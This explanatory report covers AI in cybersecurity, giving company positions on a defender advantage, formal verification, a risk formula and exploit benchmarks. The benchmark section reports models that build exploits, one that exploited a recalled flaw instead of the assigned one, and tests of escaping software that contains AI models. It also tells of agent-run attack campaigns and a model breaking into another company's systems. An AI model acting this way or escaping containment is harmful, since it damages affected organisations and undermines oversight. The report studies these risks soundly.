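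OpenAI wanted its products to bring "significant advantages for defenders", whom it described as often outnumbered and short of resources. Attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, and OpenAI wrote that no system could completely prevent misuse without severely harming defensive work. It therefore planned several layers of protection: training models to refuse requests for clear abuse, monitoring its products for suspicious activity, and having outside experts try to get past all of its defenses. It also planned to offer some abilities only to vetted defenders.

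On this view, a company has to create an advantage for defenders by deciding who can use which abilities, because better AI doesn't produce one automatically. OpenAI also expected that attackers might be able to misuse any company's frontier model, so its own precautions could solve only part of the problem.

OpenAI set out the two-stage view in April 2026 in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan introduced by Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy. OpenAI wrote that strong cyber abilities would "almost certainly" become available worldwide, because techniques spread and competitors catch up. It said the important question was whether democratic countries could turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage before then. It saw "a limited window of time to get it right", but was "confident that advanced AI can shift the balance toward defense". This is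 a claim about what is possible, and OpenAI added that the United States and its allies would have to move quickly and responsibly.

The plan has five pillars:

- *Democratizing cyber defense.* OpenAI would give vetted defenders its best cyber models, with stricter checks for stronger abilities. It hoped to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security vendors and other intermediaries, because many of them could not run such models themselves.
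- *Coordinating across government and industry.* AI companies, other businesses and public agencies would agree on the main threats, share warnings faster and decide which sectors to protect first.
- *Strengthening security around the models.* OpenAI would guard against theft, leaks and disloyal insiders, and against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on a stronger model's outputs.
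- *Preserving visibility and control.* It would monitor how people used the models and keep the ability to restrict or remove their access.
- *Enabling users to protect themselves.* ChatGPT would help ordinary people spot scams and secure their accounts. OpenAI counted more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something was a scam.

The third and fourth pillars address how to keep strong AI away from attackers, which Google's 2024 paper left largely unexplained. OpenAI's answer is only partial, because protecting its own models doesn't stop attackers from using other models. OpenAI notes in the plan that criminals can do real harm with mid-range models.

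OpenAI used this point to argue against treating the models as too dangerous for broad defensive use and limiting them to "a very small number of approved partners". It named no company, but Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that month. OpenAI argued that attackers would not wait and would use whatever tools they could get, so the best course was to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt, which it called "controlled acceleration".

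The argument for wider access is strong where attackers already have comparable tools, because withholding a model mainly hurts defenders. It is weaker for an ability that attackers do not have yet, because someone could steal or abuse each additional account, and the benefit of wider defensive use has to outweigh that risk.

### Brockman's reasons for hope and haste

OpenAI made its fullest case for the two stages in *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 essay by its president, Greg Brockman. He wrote it after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Brockman said the incident showed that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world, and called it a preview of what typical attackers would soon be able to do.

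Brockman was hopeful because AI makes it much easier to find, rank and fix the buried bugs and forgotten permissions that companies have accumulated over years. OpenAI had also started training models to write "superhumanly secure code", and he expected the models' mathematical skill to help prove that programs are secure, which people had found too laborious. He still described security as a cat-and-mouse game, but thought AI "may shift its economics in ways that fundamentally advantage defenders".

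Brockman tried this on his personal website. He asked ChatGPT, running a publicly available model, to check the site, and it found 13 problems within about 15 minutes. One was a missing setting that would have let attackers forge emails from him. He then told ChatGPT to fix the problems, which it did in about an hour, partly by clicking through the control panel in his browser. He said many of the 13 were probably not exploitable on their own.

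Brockman's case is a good example of AI giving a defender help he would not otherwise have sought. It was also unusually easy, because he owned a simple site and needed nobody's permission to change it. A hospital has to check that a fix will not interrupt patient care, and may depend on a supplier to provide one.

Open-weight models were the reason for haste. OpenAI had begun restricting its strongest cyber abilities to trusted defenders earlier in the year, but other companies had since released open-weight models that Brockman estimated were only a few months behind the best closed ones. He expected another such model at the end of August that would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His estimate is close to the seven-month lag in Microsoft's report.

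If the lag stays at a few months, each generation of closed models gives defenders a new head start, which helps only if they can use it in time. Verizon's median of 43 days for a full patch would fit within that lag, but the 43 days are counted from when a fix becomes available, and many flaws in the same study stayed at least partly unpatched.

Brockman bases his advice on OpenAI's own practices. The company's models check new code before release, continually look for ways into its systems, and sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them. OpenAI combines these uses of AI with conventional measures such as isolating networks and limiting what each account can do. Brockman gives other organizations ten steps, including getting leadership support, giving the security team an AI agent, scanning the most exposed systems immediately, and working through the backlog of known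 flaws. He says people should continue to review important changes. He recommends OpenAI's own tools but says the choice of tool matters less than starting now.

Brockman ends by asking the security community to find tools and practices that increase the power of defenders "faster than that of attackers". This is a more demanding standard than improving defense, and he presents it as work still to do.

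### The open letter of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with support from many of its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported more than 100 signatories besides OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported a total of nearly 130, including Google. A week later, OpenAI reported more than 150.

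The signatories predict that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in "the coming months", putting hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure at risk. They also write that decisive action during the defenders' window could make the digital world much more secure. They don't say that defenders are ahead or that AI will favor them whatever happens. The prediction about attacks is easier to check than the claim about security, although the signatories don't say how many months they mean or measure how widespread attacks are now.

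Several events help explain the timing. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned in June that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). The US government had cut CISA's staff by about a third the year before. Axios also reported a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, including one on US water systems that used an apparently AI-generated script.

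The letter sets out three principles. The first is that current security practice will not be enough, because old bugs, weak logins and unpatched software have left systems exposed and many security teams lack resources. The second is that more defenders should have AI with strong cyber skills, and organizations should share tools and tested fixes. The third is that the response has to be collective and global, because cyber abilities are advancing worldwide.

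The signatories add that this worldwide advance "can be a net positive" because no single company should control the future. This sounds more like OpenAI than Anthropic, which warned in April that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. Companies often sign joint letters without agreeing with every sentence, so Anthropic's signature is weak evidence that it changed its mind.

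The letter makes requests of four groups:

- Every organization should make cyber defense an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and demand better security in what it buys and builds, including code written by AI. Where it cannot patch a system without disrupting an essential service, it should protect the system in some other way.
- Cybersecurity companies and their technology partners should test defenses continuously against the strongest AI, help infrastructure operators install AI tools and share what they learn. They should measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work.
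- Governments should coordinate defense, fund essential services that cannot afford it, widen access to defensive AI and "impose costs on attackers".
- Frontier AI companies should provide responsible access to models, "significant funding", training and practical help. They should also make AI agents traceable and share credible assessments of threats.

Axios pointed out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. TechInformed made the same criticism and added that the letter doesn't specify which companies will provide the help or when. TechInformed also noted that some signatories linked the appeal to products they already sold. The password manager company 1Password, for example, promoted its integrations with AI agents.

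The criticism of the letter is fair, but it applies less to OpenAI, which announced separate commitments alongside it. According to SecurityWeek, these were subsidized access to its cyber models for public bodies, nonprofits and infrastructure operators, a program for testing companies' defenses, and continued publication of security tools and findings. On September 3, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical help, which it wanted defenders to use within six months.

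Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. This could cost OpenAI far less than $1 billion, and a small water utility cannot spend the credit on the engineer it may need to install the fixes. OpenAI seems aware of this staffing problem, since the program includes hands-on assistance and a pilot that trains public-sector and water-system defenders.

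### Differences over length, cause and remedy

Neither company has said when the second stage will begin. Anthropic estimates that competitors will match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months and says that defending the world's infrastructure might take years. Together, these statements imply that the transition will continue well after attackers get such tools. OpenAI talks mostly about the coming months and a narrowing window. Its language is compatible with a long transition, but it puts more emphasis on what defenders can do before attackers catch up. Among these companies' representatives, only Venables of Google has so far given a range of years for defenders to move clearly ahead.

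The two companies also emphasize different causes. Since May, Anthropic's main explanation has been that people fix flaws more slowly than AI finds them, a problem made worse by the prospect that other developers will release strong models without safeguards. OpenAI has put more weight on the spread of capable models and on defenders who lack AI or have been slow to adopt it. Giving defenders access to good models would solve much of the problem if OpenAI is right, but could initially add to the backlog of unfixed flaws if Anthropic is right. OpenAI moved toward Anthropic's explanation in September, when it wrote that the goal was "not just to find more vulnerabilities, but to fix them faster".

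The two companies' remedies have also become more similar. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group, while OpenAI argued for wide access among vetted defenders. By August, Anthropic was letting business customers run security scans with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without direct access to the model. OpenAI keeps its specialized cyber models for approved organizations. Amodei's call to give safety measures time to catch up goes further than the proposals to speed up defense in OpenAI's plan and Brockman's essay.

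The companies still differ on how hard to push software maintainers. OpenAI said in 2025 that it preferred collaboration to rigid disclosure timelines, which can pressure developers. Anthropic is about to shorten its disclosure deadlines, so more of the flaws it reports could become public before anyone has fixed them.

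## The arguments for a lasting defender advantage

The companies that expect defenders to win in the long run give four main reasons. They say that earlier security tools ended up helping defenders more, that defenders know their own systems better than attackers do, that developers can catch flaws before software ships, and that AI can write safer code and prove properties of that code. Each reason has some force but depends on defenders improving faster than attackers.

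### The precedent of fuzzers

Carlini and colleagues base their forecast on the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. When people first used fuzzers on a large scale, some feared that attackers would find flaws faster. The researchers say this happened, but that fuzzers are now a critical part of defense. Google's OSS-Fuzz project, for example, uses them to test important open-source software. The researchers expect language models to follow the same path "eventually".

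A search tool can give both sides the same list of flaws and still help defenders more over time. In the interview that Rosenblatt introduced, the security author Bruce Schneier explained that once a defender fixes a flaw, it is gone forever. An attacker can use the flaw only until then. If both sides keep searching the same code, the number of flaws should fall, as long as users install the fixes and programmers don't add new flaws just as fast.

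In an online discussion of the post by Carlini and colleagues, a commenter who said they had created afl-fuzz, a widely used fuzzer, agreed with the comparison. The commenter estimated that fuzzers and related tools had already automated at least 80% of vulnerability research, and wrote that afl-fuzz could have come with a press release calling it too dangerous to share. The commenter acknowledged that fuzzers had visibly strained open-source projects but added, "We survived," which is a weaker claim than saying that defenders gained an advantage.

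The main problem with the comparison is that a fuzzer only produces crashes, which a person still has to turn into exploits, whereas AI can now do both. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a similar objection about Metasploit, the hacking toolkit that Google compared with AI in 2024. Metasploit made existing exploits easy to use, but somebody still had to write them, choose a target and run the attack. Defenses also improved in those years. Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for two months to concentrate on security, and later shipped an update that turned on a firewall by default. One company could protect many of the world's computers that way, whereas today's exposed systems come from thousands of vendors.

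Ezra and Zhang think EternalBlue is a better precedent than fuzzers. The US National Security Agency built this Windows exploit, which leaked in April 2017, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw. The WannaCry outbreak came 59 days after the patch and disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. It showed what can happen when a working exploit suddenly becomes freely available and many organizations have not installed the fix. But the two precedents are compatible. The transitional period could bring similar harm, and the history of fuzzers would still give reason to hope that defenders will have the advantage afterward.

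AI models also find flaws that fuzzers miss, so the cleanup may take longer this time. One such flaw was in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that researchers have fuzzed heavily. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up each video frame, and uses the number 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them gets the same number as the marker, and the program writes outside its allotted memory. Normal videos have only a few slices per frame, and the flaw went unnoticed for 16 years until Mythos Preview found it. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit, but its discovery suggests that even well-tested software has more flaws than fuzzing revealed.

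### What defenders know about their own systems

In 2026, Google added the argument that defenders know more about their organization than attackers do. According to *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage* (deSouza, 2026), an attacker has to probe an organization from outside and knows little about it even after getting in, while the defender knows where everything is, how each application behaves and which team owns it. This knowledge used to be scattered across separate security tools, and deSouza argues that AI can now combine it into a "decisive defender's advantage".

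According to this argument, defenders can have an advantage even if attackers use the same model, because defenders can give it internal code, design documents and logs. For example, a model can better judge whether a login at three in the morning is suspicious if it has records of whose account it is and when that person usually works.

deSouza's example is the bank Morgan Stanley, which he says cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A fall from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is about 97%, while a 99.9% fall would mean under three seconds, so the figures may not all measure the same thing. He also reports that the handoff between the first and second stages of an attack now takes 22 seconds, down from eight hours. A defender who needs 90 seconds could still be too slow to prevent the second stage. The article promotes Google's security products,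 and the bank is a customer with far more resources than most.

Attackers can often get the same information. Anyone can read open-source code, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could also build exploits for closed-source software by reverse-engineering it. An attacker who takes over an employee's account or computer can also see some of what insiders see. Ezra and Zhang report that thieves stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance through one engineer's laptop.

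Many defenders also know less about their systems than deSouza suggests. Brockman was only vaguely familiar with many of the settings that ChatGPT corrected on his own website. deSouza also warns about employees who download models and run agents without telling their IT department. An organization has to gather its records and give an AI system access to them before it gains much from knowing its systems better than attackers do. Small organizations may not have the staff to do that, and the collected records would be very useful to any attacker who reached them.

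### Fixing flaws before release

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage in the long term by fixing flaws before software is released, when nobody is running it and so nobody can attack it. If a developer fixes a flaw at that stage, there is no need for disclosure, attackers have no patch to study, and users have nothing to install. Schneier imagines AI flaw-finders built into compilers, the tools that turn a programmer's code into a program a computer can run, and expects developers to then produce largely bug-free code. At OpenAI, Brockman hopes to eliminate some classes of vulnerability from new code, and says the company wants to do more than produce extra findings for people to check.

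Prevention does little about code already in use, which Schneier gives as one reason attackers benefit more in the short term. Ellis (2026) writes in *Dichotomies* that AI could rewrite much of today's deployed software within 18 months, but that nobody could practically put the new versions into use that quickly. Some systems will never get a new version. Ezra and Zhang describe attacks in autumn 2026 on supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer receive updates and whose weaknesses had been public for months.

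A developer who checks a program before release with the best model of 2026 may face an attacker who searches it with a much better one in 2028. The developer can check again with the newer model, but any flaws found after release need a patch, which users have to install. Checking code before release therefore works best if models eventually get so good that later ones find few additional flaws.

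AI may also add flaws by writing code. *AI is changing cybersecurity in quick and terrifying ways* (Miller, 2026) describes the spread of AI as creating new vulnerabilities that other AI then exploits. Making code safer may not solve this, because AI also makes code much easier to produce. If developers shipped ten times as much code with half as many flaws per line, they would ship five times as many flaws.

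### Proving that code is safe

Formal verification could offer more certainty than any search for flaws, since a search can miss some. It involves stating precisely what a program must or must not do, such as never writing outside its own memory, and then proving mathematically that this holds for every input the statement covers. A valid proof rules out violations within its assumptions. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects had them.

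AI is well suited to proving code correct because a small program called a proof checker can test every step. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a model may write nonsense, but the checker will reject it and the model can try again. He would rather have AI prove its own code correct than have people review it, which could address the flaws in AI-written code.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with tests from OSS-Fuzz, which are small programs that pass an input to part of a library to see whether it crashes. The team turned the expected result into a mathematical statement, and Claude wrote a proof for the proof checker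 Rocq.

The work took a few weeks and covered 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs, so it can miss a case like FFmpeg's 65,536 slices.

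The attempt to prove the code safe also uncovered bugs. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site OpenNET, reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds that fuzzing had missed. Attackers could use the same method to look for flaws in unverified code.

The proofs do not show that the 123 libraries are free of bugs. They cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use, and they assume a program that runs a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. According to OpenNET, they also leave out problems caused by linking to other code while the program runs and by faulty hardware. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the corrected code and does not help users of the old version.

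The proofs are also limited to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that is easier to model than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. That limit may not last long. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof covering a complete Linux process on x86, which Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first of its kind (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Both projects examined compiled programs, so their proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct, and developers could benefit without rewriting old code in a special language.

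A harder limit is that a program can run without crashing and still be insecure. For example, a bank's website might let one customer see another's account. This is a logic bug, in which software breaks the often unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can rule out a logic bug only if somebody has written down the rule it would break.

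*What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes the same point about a language for checking software designs: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so this is also an argument for their services, but it would be true anyway.

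Anthropic's project included some richer specifications. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. The differences were known edge cases. The test was useful because a proof cannot show that the description itself is right.

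Flaws can also survive in the software underneath a verified program. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed another version of zlib, verified with a system called Lean, and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but likewise warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

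Formal verification is still probably the best of the four reasons to expect a lasting advantage. A valid proof holds even against a better model, which could find flaws that an earlier search missed. Attackers would have to look for unverified code, a bad assumption, an insecure setting or a person to deceive. Those would remain common for years, since most of the breaches in Verizon's study did not begin with a software flaw.

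### Attackers can choose the weakest target

All four arguments are about what defenders could do with AI, but attackers can concentrate on the organizations that don't do it. Until recently, small organizations had some protection because a skilled attacker's time was expensive. Ezra and Zhang point out that mass attacks always hit these organizations, but a hands-on attack was rarely worth the trouble. AI reduces the cost of nearly every step of a hands-on attack, from studying a network to adapting an exploit for an unusual system.

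They describe a campaign that began on August 31, 2026, when one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program that many schools and offices use. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and reached their first real victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organizations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so restrictions on the leading closed models would not have prevented the campaign. The case is evidence, at least for now, against Google's 2024 expectation that AI would help the weakest defenders most.

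Better tools may not be enough to make organizations fix vulnerabilities faster, either. Schneier argues that being vulnerable is often cheaper for a company than being secure, because customers and the rest of society bear much of the cost of a breach. He also expects software vendors to object if customers start modifying their products every other day on an AI's advice. These problems call for changes in liability, contracts or regulation.

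### A worked example with 50 flaws

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how much defenders have to improve. Suppose an organization has N flaws in its systems. It fixes each one in time with probability d, and an attacker exploits each remaining flaw with probability a. The chance that a particular flaw lets the attacker in is then a(1 − d). The attacker fails only if all N flaws fail to provide a way in, so the chance of at least one success is:

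1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

For an organization with 50 flaws, this gives:

| Situation | Fixed in time (d) | Remaining flaws exploited (a) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 20% | about 64% |
| Fixing improves more | 99% | 80% | about 33% |
| Exploiting improves more | 93% | 80% | about 94% |

Defenders and attackers both improve in the last two rows, and the attacker is equally good in each. The organization ends up safer in one and less safe in the other because it leaves a different share of flaws unfixed. Since the attacker has become four times as likely to exploit a remaining flaw, the unfixed share has to fall by three quarters, from 10% to 2.5%, just to keep the risk at 64%. Raising the share of flaws fixed from 90% to 93% falls far short of the 97.5% required.

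The formula also somewhat supports the long-run forecast, because attackers cannot exploit more than 100% of the remaining flaws, while defenders can keep reducing the number that remain. Against an attacker who never fails, an organization that fixes 98% of flaws in time again faces a 64% risk. But the defender's dilemma still applies, because the organization would have to fix about 99.8% to bring the risk below 10%.

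Prevention and proofs would help by reducing N. In the last row of the table, the organization would need to cut its flaws from 50 to about 18 to return to its original risk. AI could also raise N by revealing kinds of flaws that nobody could find before or by writing more flawed code.

The calculation assumes that each flaw is fixed or exploited independently of the others. In practice, an organization that is slow to install one patch is probably slow with the rest. Suppose that half of all organizations fix every flaw and the other half fix 80%, which still averages 90%. If attackers exploit 20% of the remaining flaws, the average risk falls from 64% to about 44%, but it is zero for the first half and 87% for the second. An average can therefore hide a growing gap between strong and weak defenders.

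The formula also treats each flaw as a complete way in, although the WordPress attack needed two flaws together and a second layer of defense can stop an attacker who has exploited one. It also covers only one organization. If an attacker is willing to target any of ten similar organizations, each with a 33% risk, the chance of getting into at least one is about 98%, again assuming independence.

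Real data give only a rough idea of a. Ezra and Zhang cite a finding that attackers had been seen exploiting only about 6% of published vulnerabilities. That figure differs from a because it includes flaws that many organizations had fixed and misses attacks that nobody noticed. But Timothée Chauvin of Epoch AI, whom they quote, thinks most of the rest went unexploited because attackers lacked the time. If he is right, AI could raise a by much more than the factor of four in the example.

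Some of the companies' reasoning holds by logic. Attackers can't exploit a flaw on a system where it has been removed, and a valid proof covers every case within its assumptions. Most of the rest is empirical, including whether language models will develop as fuzzers did, whether defenders make good use of what they know, and whether AI makes new code safer overall. Controlled tests and misuse reports can help measure how fast a is rising, and patching records can do the same for d. N is the hardest to measure because nobody can count undiscovered flaws.

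## Tests of how well models find, exploit and fix flaws

AI companies test their models' hacking skills before release and usually publish the results in a system card, a long document about a model's abilities and risks. Most of these tests measure how well a model finds, exploits or fixes flaws. Skill at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Skill at exploiting them mostly helps attackers, although defenders also build exploits to learn which flaws are serious. Skill at fixing them helps defenders. If models improved much more at exploiting than at fixing, that would be some evidence that AI was shifting the balance toward attackers. But the companies publish many scores for exploiting and very few for fixing, so outsiders can only partly compare the two.

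### The tests of 2025

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a person or model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench is a public set of 40 such challenges from four contests. Claude took 38 minutes to solve one that involved extracting malware from recorded network traffic and decrypting it, which Anthropic estimated would take a skilled person at least an hour. With ten attempts at each challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the Cybench challenges in October 2025, while a model Anthropic had released that February solved 35.9%. OpenAI reported an even faster rise on capture-the-flag challenges, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

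In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic gave it, on every one of ten attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that Cybench is no longer informative about the strongest models. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag test by September for the same reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

CyberGym is closer to real security work. It contains 1,507 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in open-source software. In each task, the model gets a short description of a flaw and has to reproduce the flaw. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9% of tasks when Anthropic limited it to $2 per task, and on 66.7% with 30 attempts at each, which cost about $45 per task. Mythos Preview later reached 83% with a single attempt, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

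Sonnet 4.5 also found previously unreported flaws in 5% of projects with one attempt and in over 33% with 30. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success in every project, 30 attempts would have found new flaws in about 79% of projects. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the model finds new flaws easily in some projects and rarely in others. A maintainer who scans once could still miss flaws that an attacker finds by paying for 30 scans.

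### What OpenAI counts as High and Critical

OpenAI uses tests like these to decide which safeguards a model needs. In February 2026, it first treated a model as "High", the level for models that can build zero-day exploits or help with complex break-ins. GPT-5.6, released that summer, was still at this level. OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself.

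GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first OpenAI model to reach the next level, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again includes tests for this level.

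Both levels describe what a model could do for an attacker. A Critical rating is good evidence that attackers would gain a lot from unrestricted access, but it does not show that defenders would gain less, because they could use the same model to find the flaws first.

### The reversal of spring 2026

By April 2026, the Firefox result behind Anthropic's claim that defenders have the advantage was out of date. Opus 4.6 had built two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview built 181. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview also came close to a working exploit in 29 other attempts.

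Anthropic turned the earlier experiment into a standard test. It gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, with five trials per group, for 250 in total. In each trial, the model had to work out which crashes were useful and build an exploit that copied a secret file. If the 181 successes came from one full set of 250 trials, Mythos Preview succeeded about 72% of the time.

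The result was narrower than the number makes it look, because almost every success relied on the same two flaws, both of which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It was much more reliable at exploitation than Opus 4.6, but it used only four different flaws across both versions of the test. Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

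The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, so an exploit that passed could not by itself have taken over an ordinary user's machine. This limitation was serious at first, but later results have made it less important. Outside the test, Mythos Preview combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done something similar using flaws it had found itself. It took 29 hours to do this against a version of a browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to make the exploit work against the official release.

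In a second Anthropic test, exploiting flaws improved more than finding them. The company runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third, and never gained full control. Its successor, Mythos Preview, caused 595 at the lowest levels, a little more than twice as many, and gained full control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic's argument from March had depended on Opus 4.6 being weak at exploiting flaws.

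Some observers did not notice the jump. Epoch AI explains that a few had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that scores on the first benchmarks used to compare the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, which can hide differences in ability. Newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits.

Some later models have again been better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model without specific training in cybersecurity, had improved at finding vulnerabilities but was "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, did much better than Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test, according to Anthropic. Defenders might therefore keep some of the advantage Anthropic described in March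 while attackers can use only models like Opus 5, but they would lose it once attackers get a model like Mythos 5.

### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. Attackers are in a similar position on the day a patch comes out, as were those who attacked WordPress sites within hours of the fix. The model earns credit for each of 16 steps toward running its own code on the target, and its score combines its progress over five attempts. Higher scores suggest that users have less time to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw, but the test cannot measure how quickly users install patches.

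GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warned that the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test with 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also found and exploited two zero-days during this test.

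The lower score better indicates how the model handles unfamiliar flaws. But the perfect score also matters for security, because an attacker targeting a computer that has missed years of updates can benefit as much from a model's memory as from its reasoning.

ExploitGym is larger and stricter, with 869 challenges covering ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets a flaw and an input that triggers it, and receives credit only for a complete exploit of that flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version for approved security workers. It scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for the previous cyber model, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for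 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same setup.

Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks and reported in May that Mythos Preview was the strongest model on each. The scores may still be accurate, and OpenAI's use of the same tests makes the two companies' models easier to compare. But OpenAI changes some details of the scoring and setup, so small differences between the companies' scores may mean little.

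Comparing two models from one company avoids much of this problem. OpenAI's system card and the test with recent flaws show how far its models advanced between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Exploit newly published browser flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
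| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that used to contain AI models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. These results seem to conflict with the browser exploit that OpenAI reported, possibly because OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 agents for many hours on a single target. A model that fails in a short test can still succeed for an attacker with more time and money, and OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

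### Simulated attacks on whole networks

A real break-in usually takes more than one exploit, because the attacker has to get into a network, move between computers and reach something valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests whether models can carry out a complete attack on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. By May, it had also become the first model to solve both of the institute's ranges from start to finish. Anthropic described a similar outside test on networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security and no active defenses.

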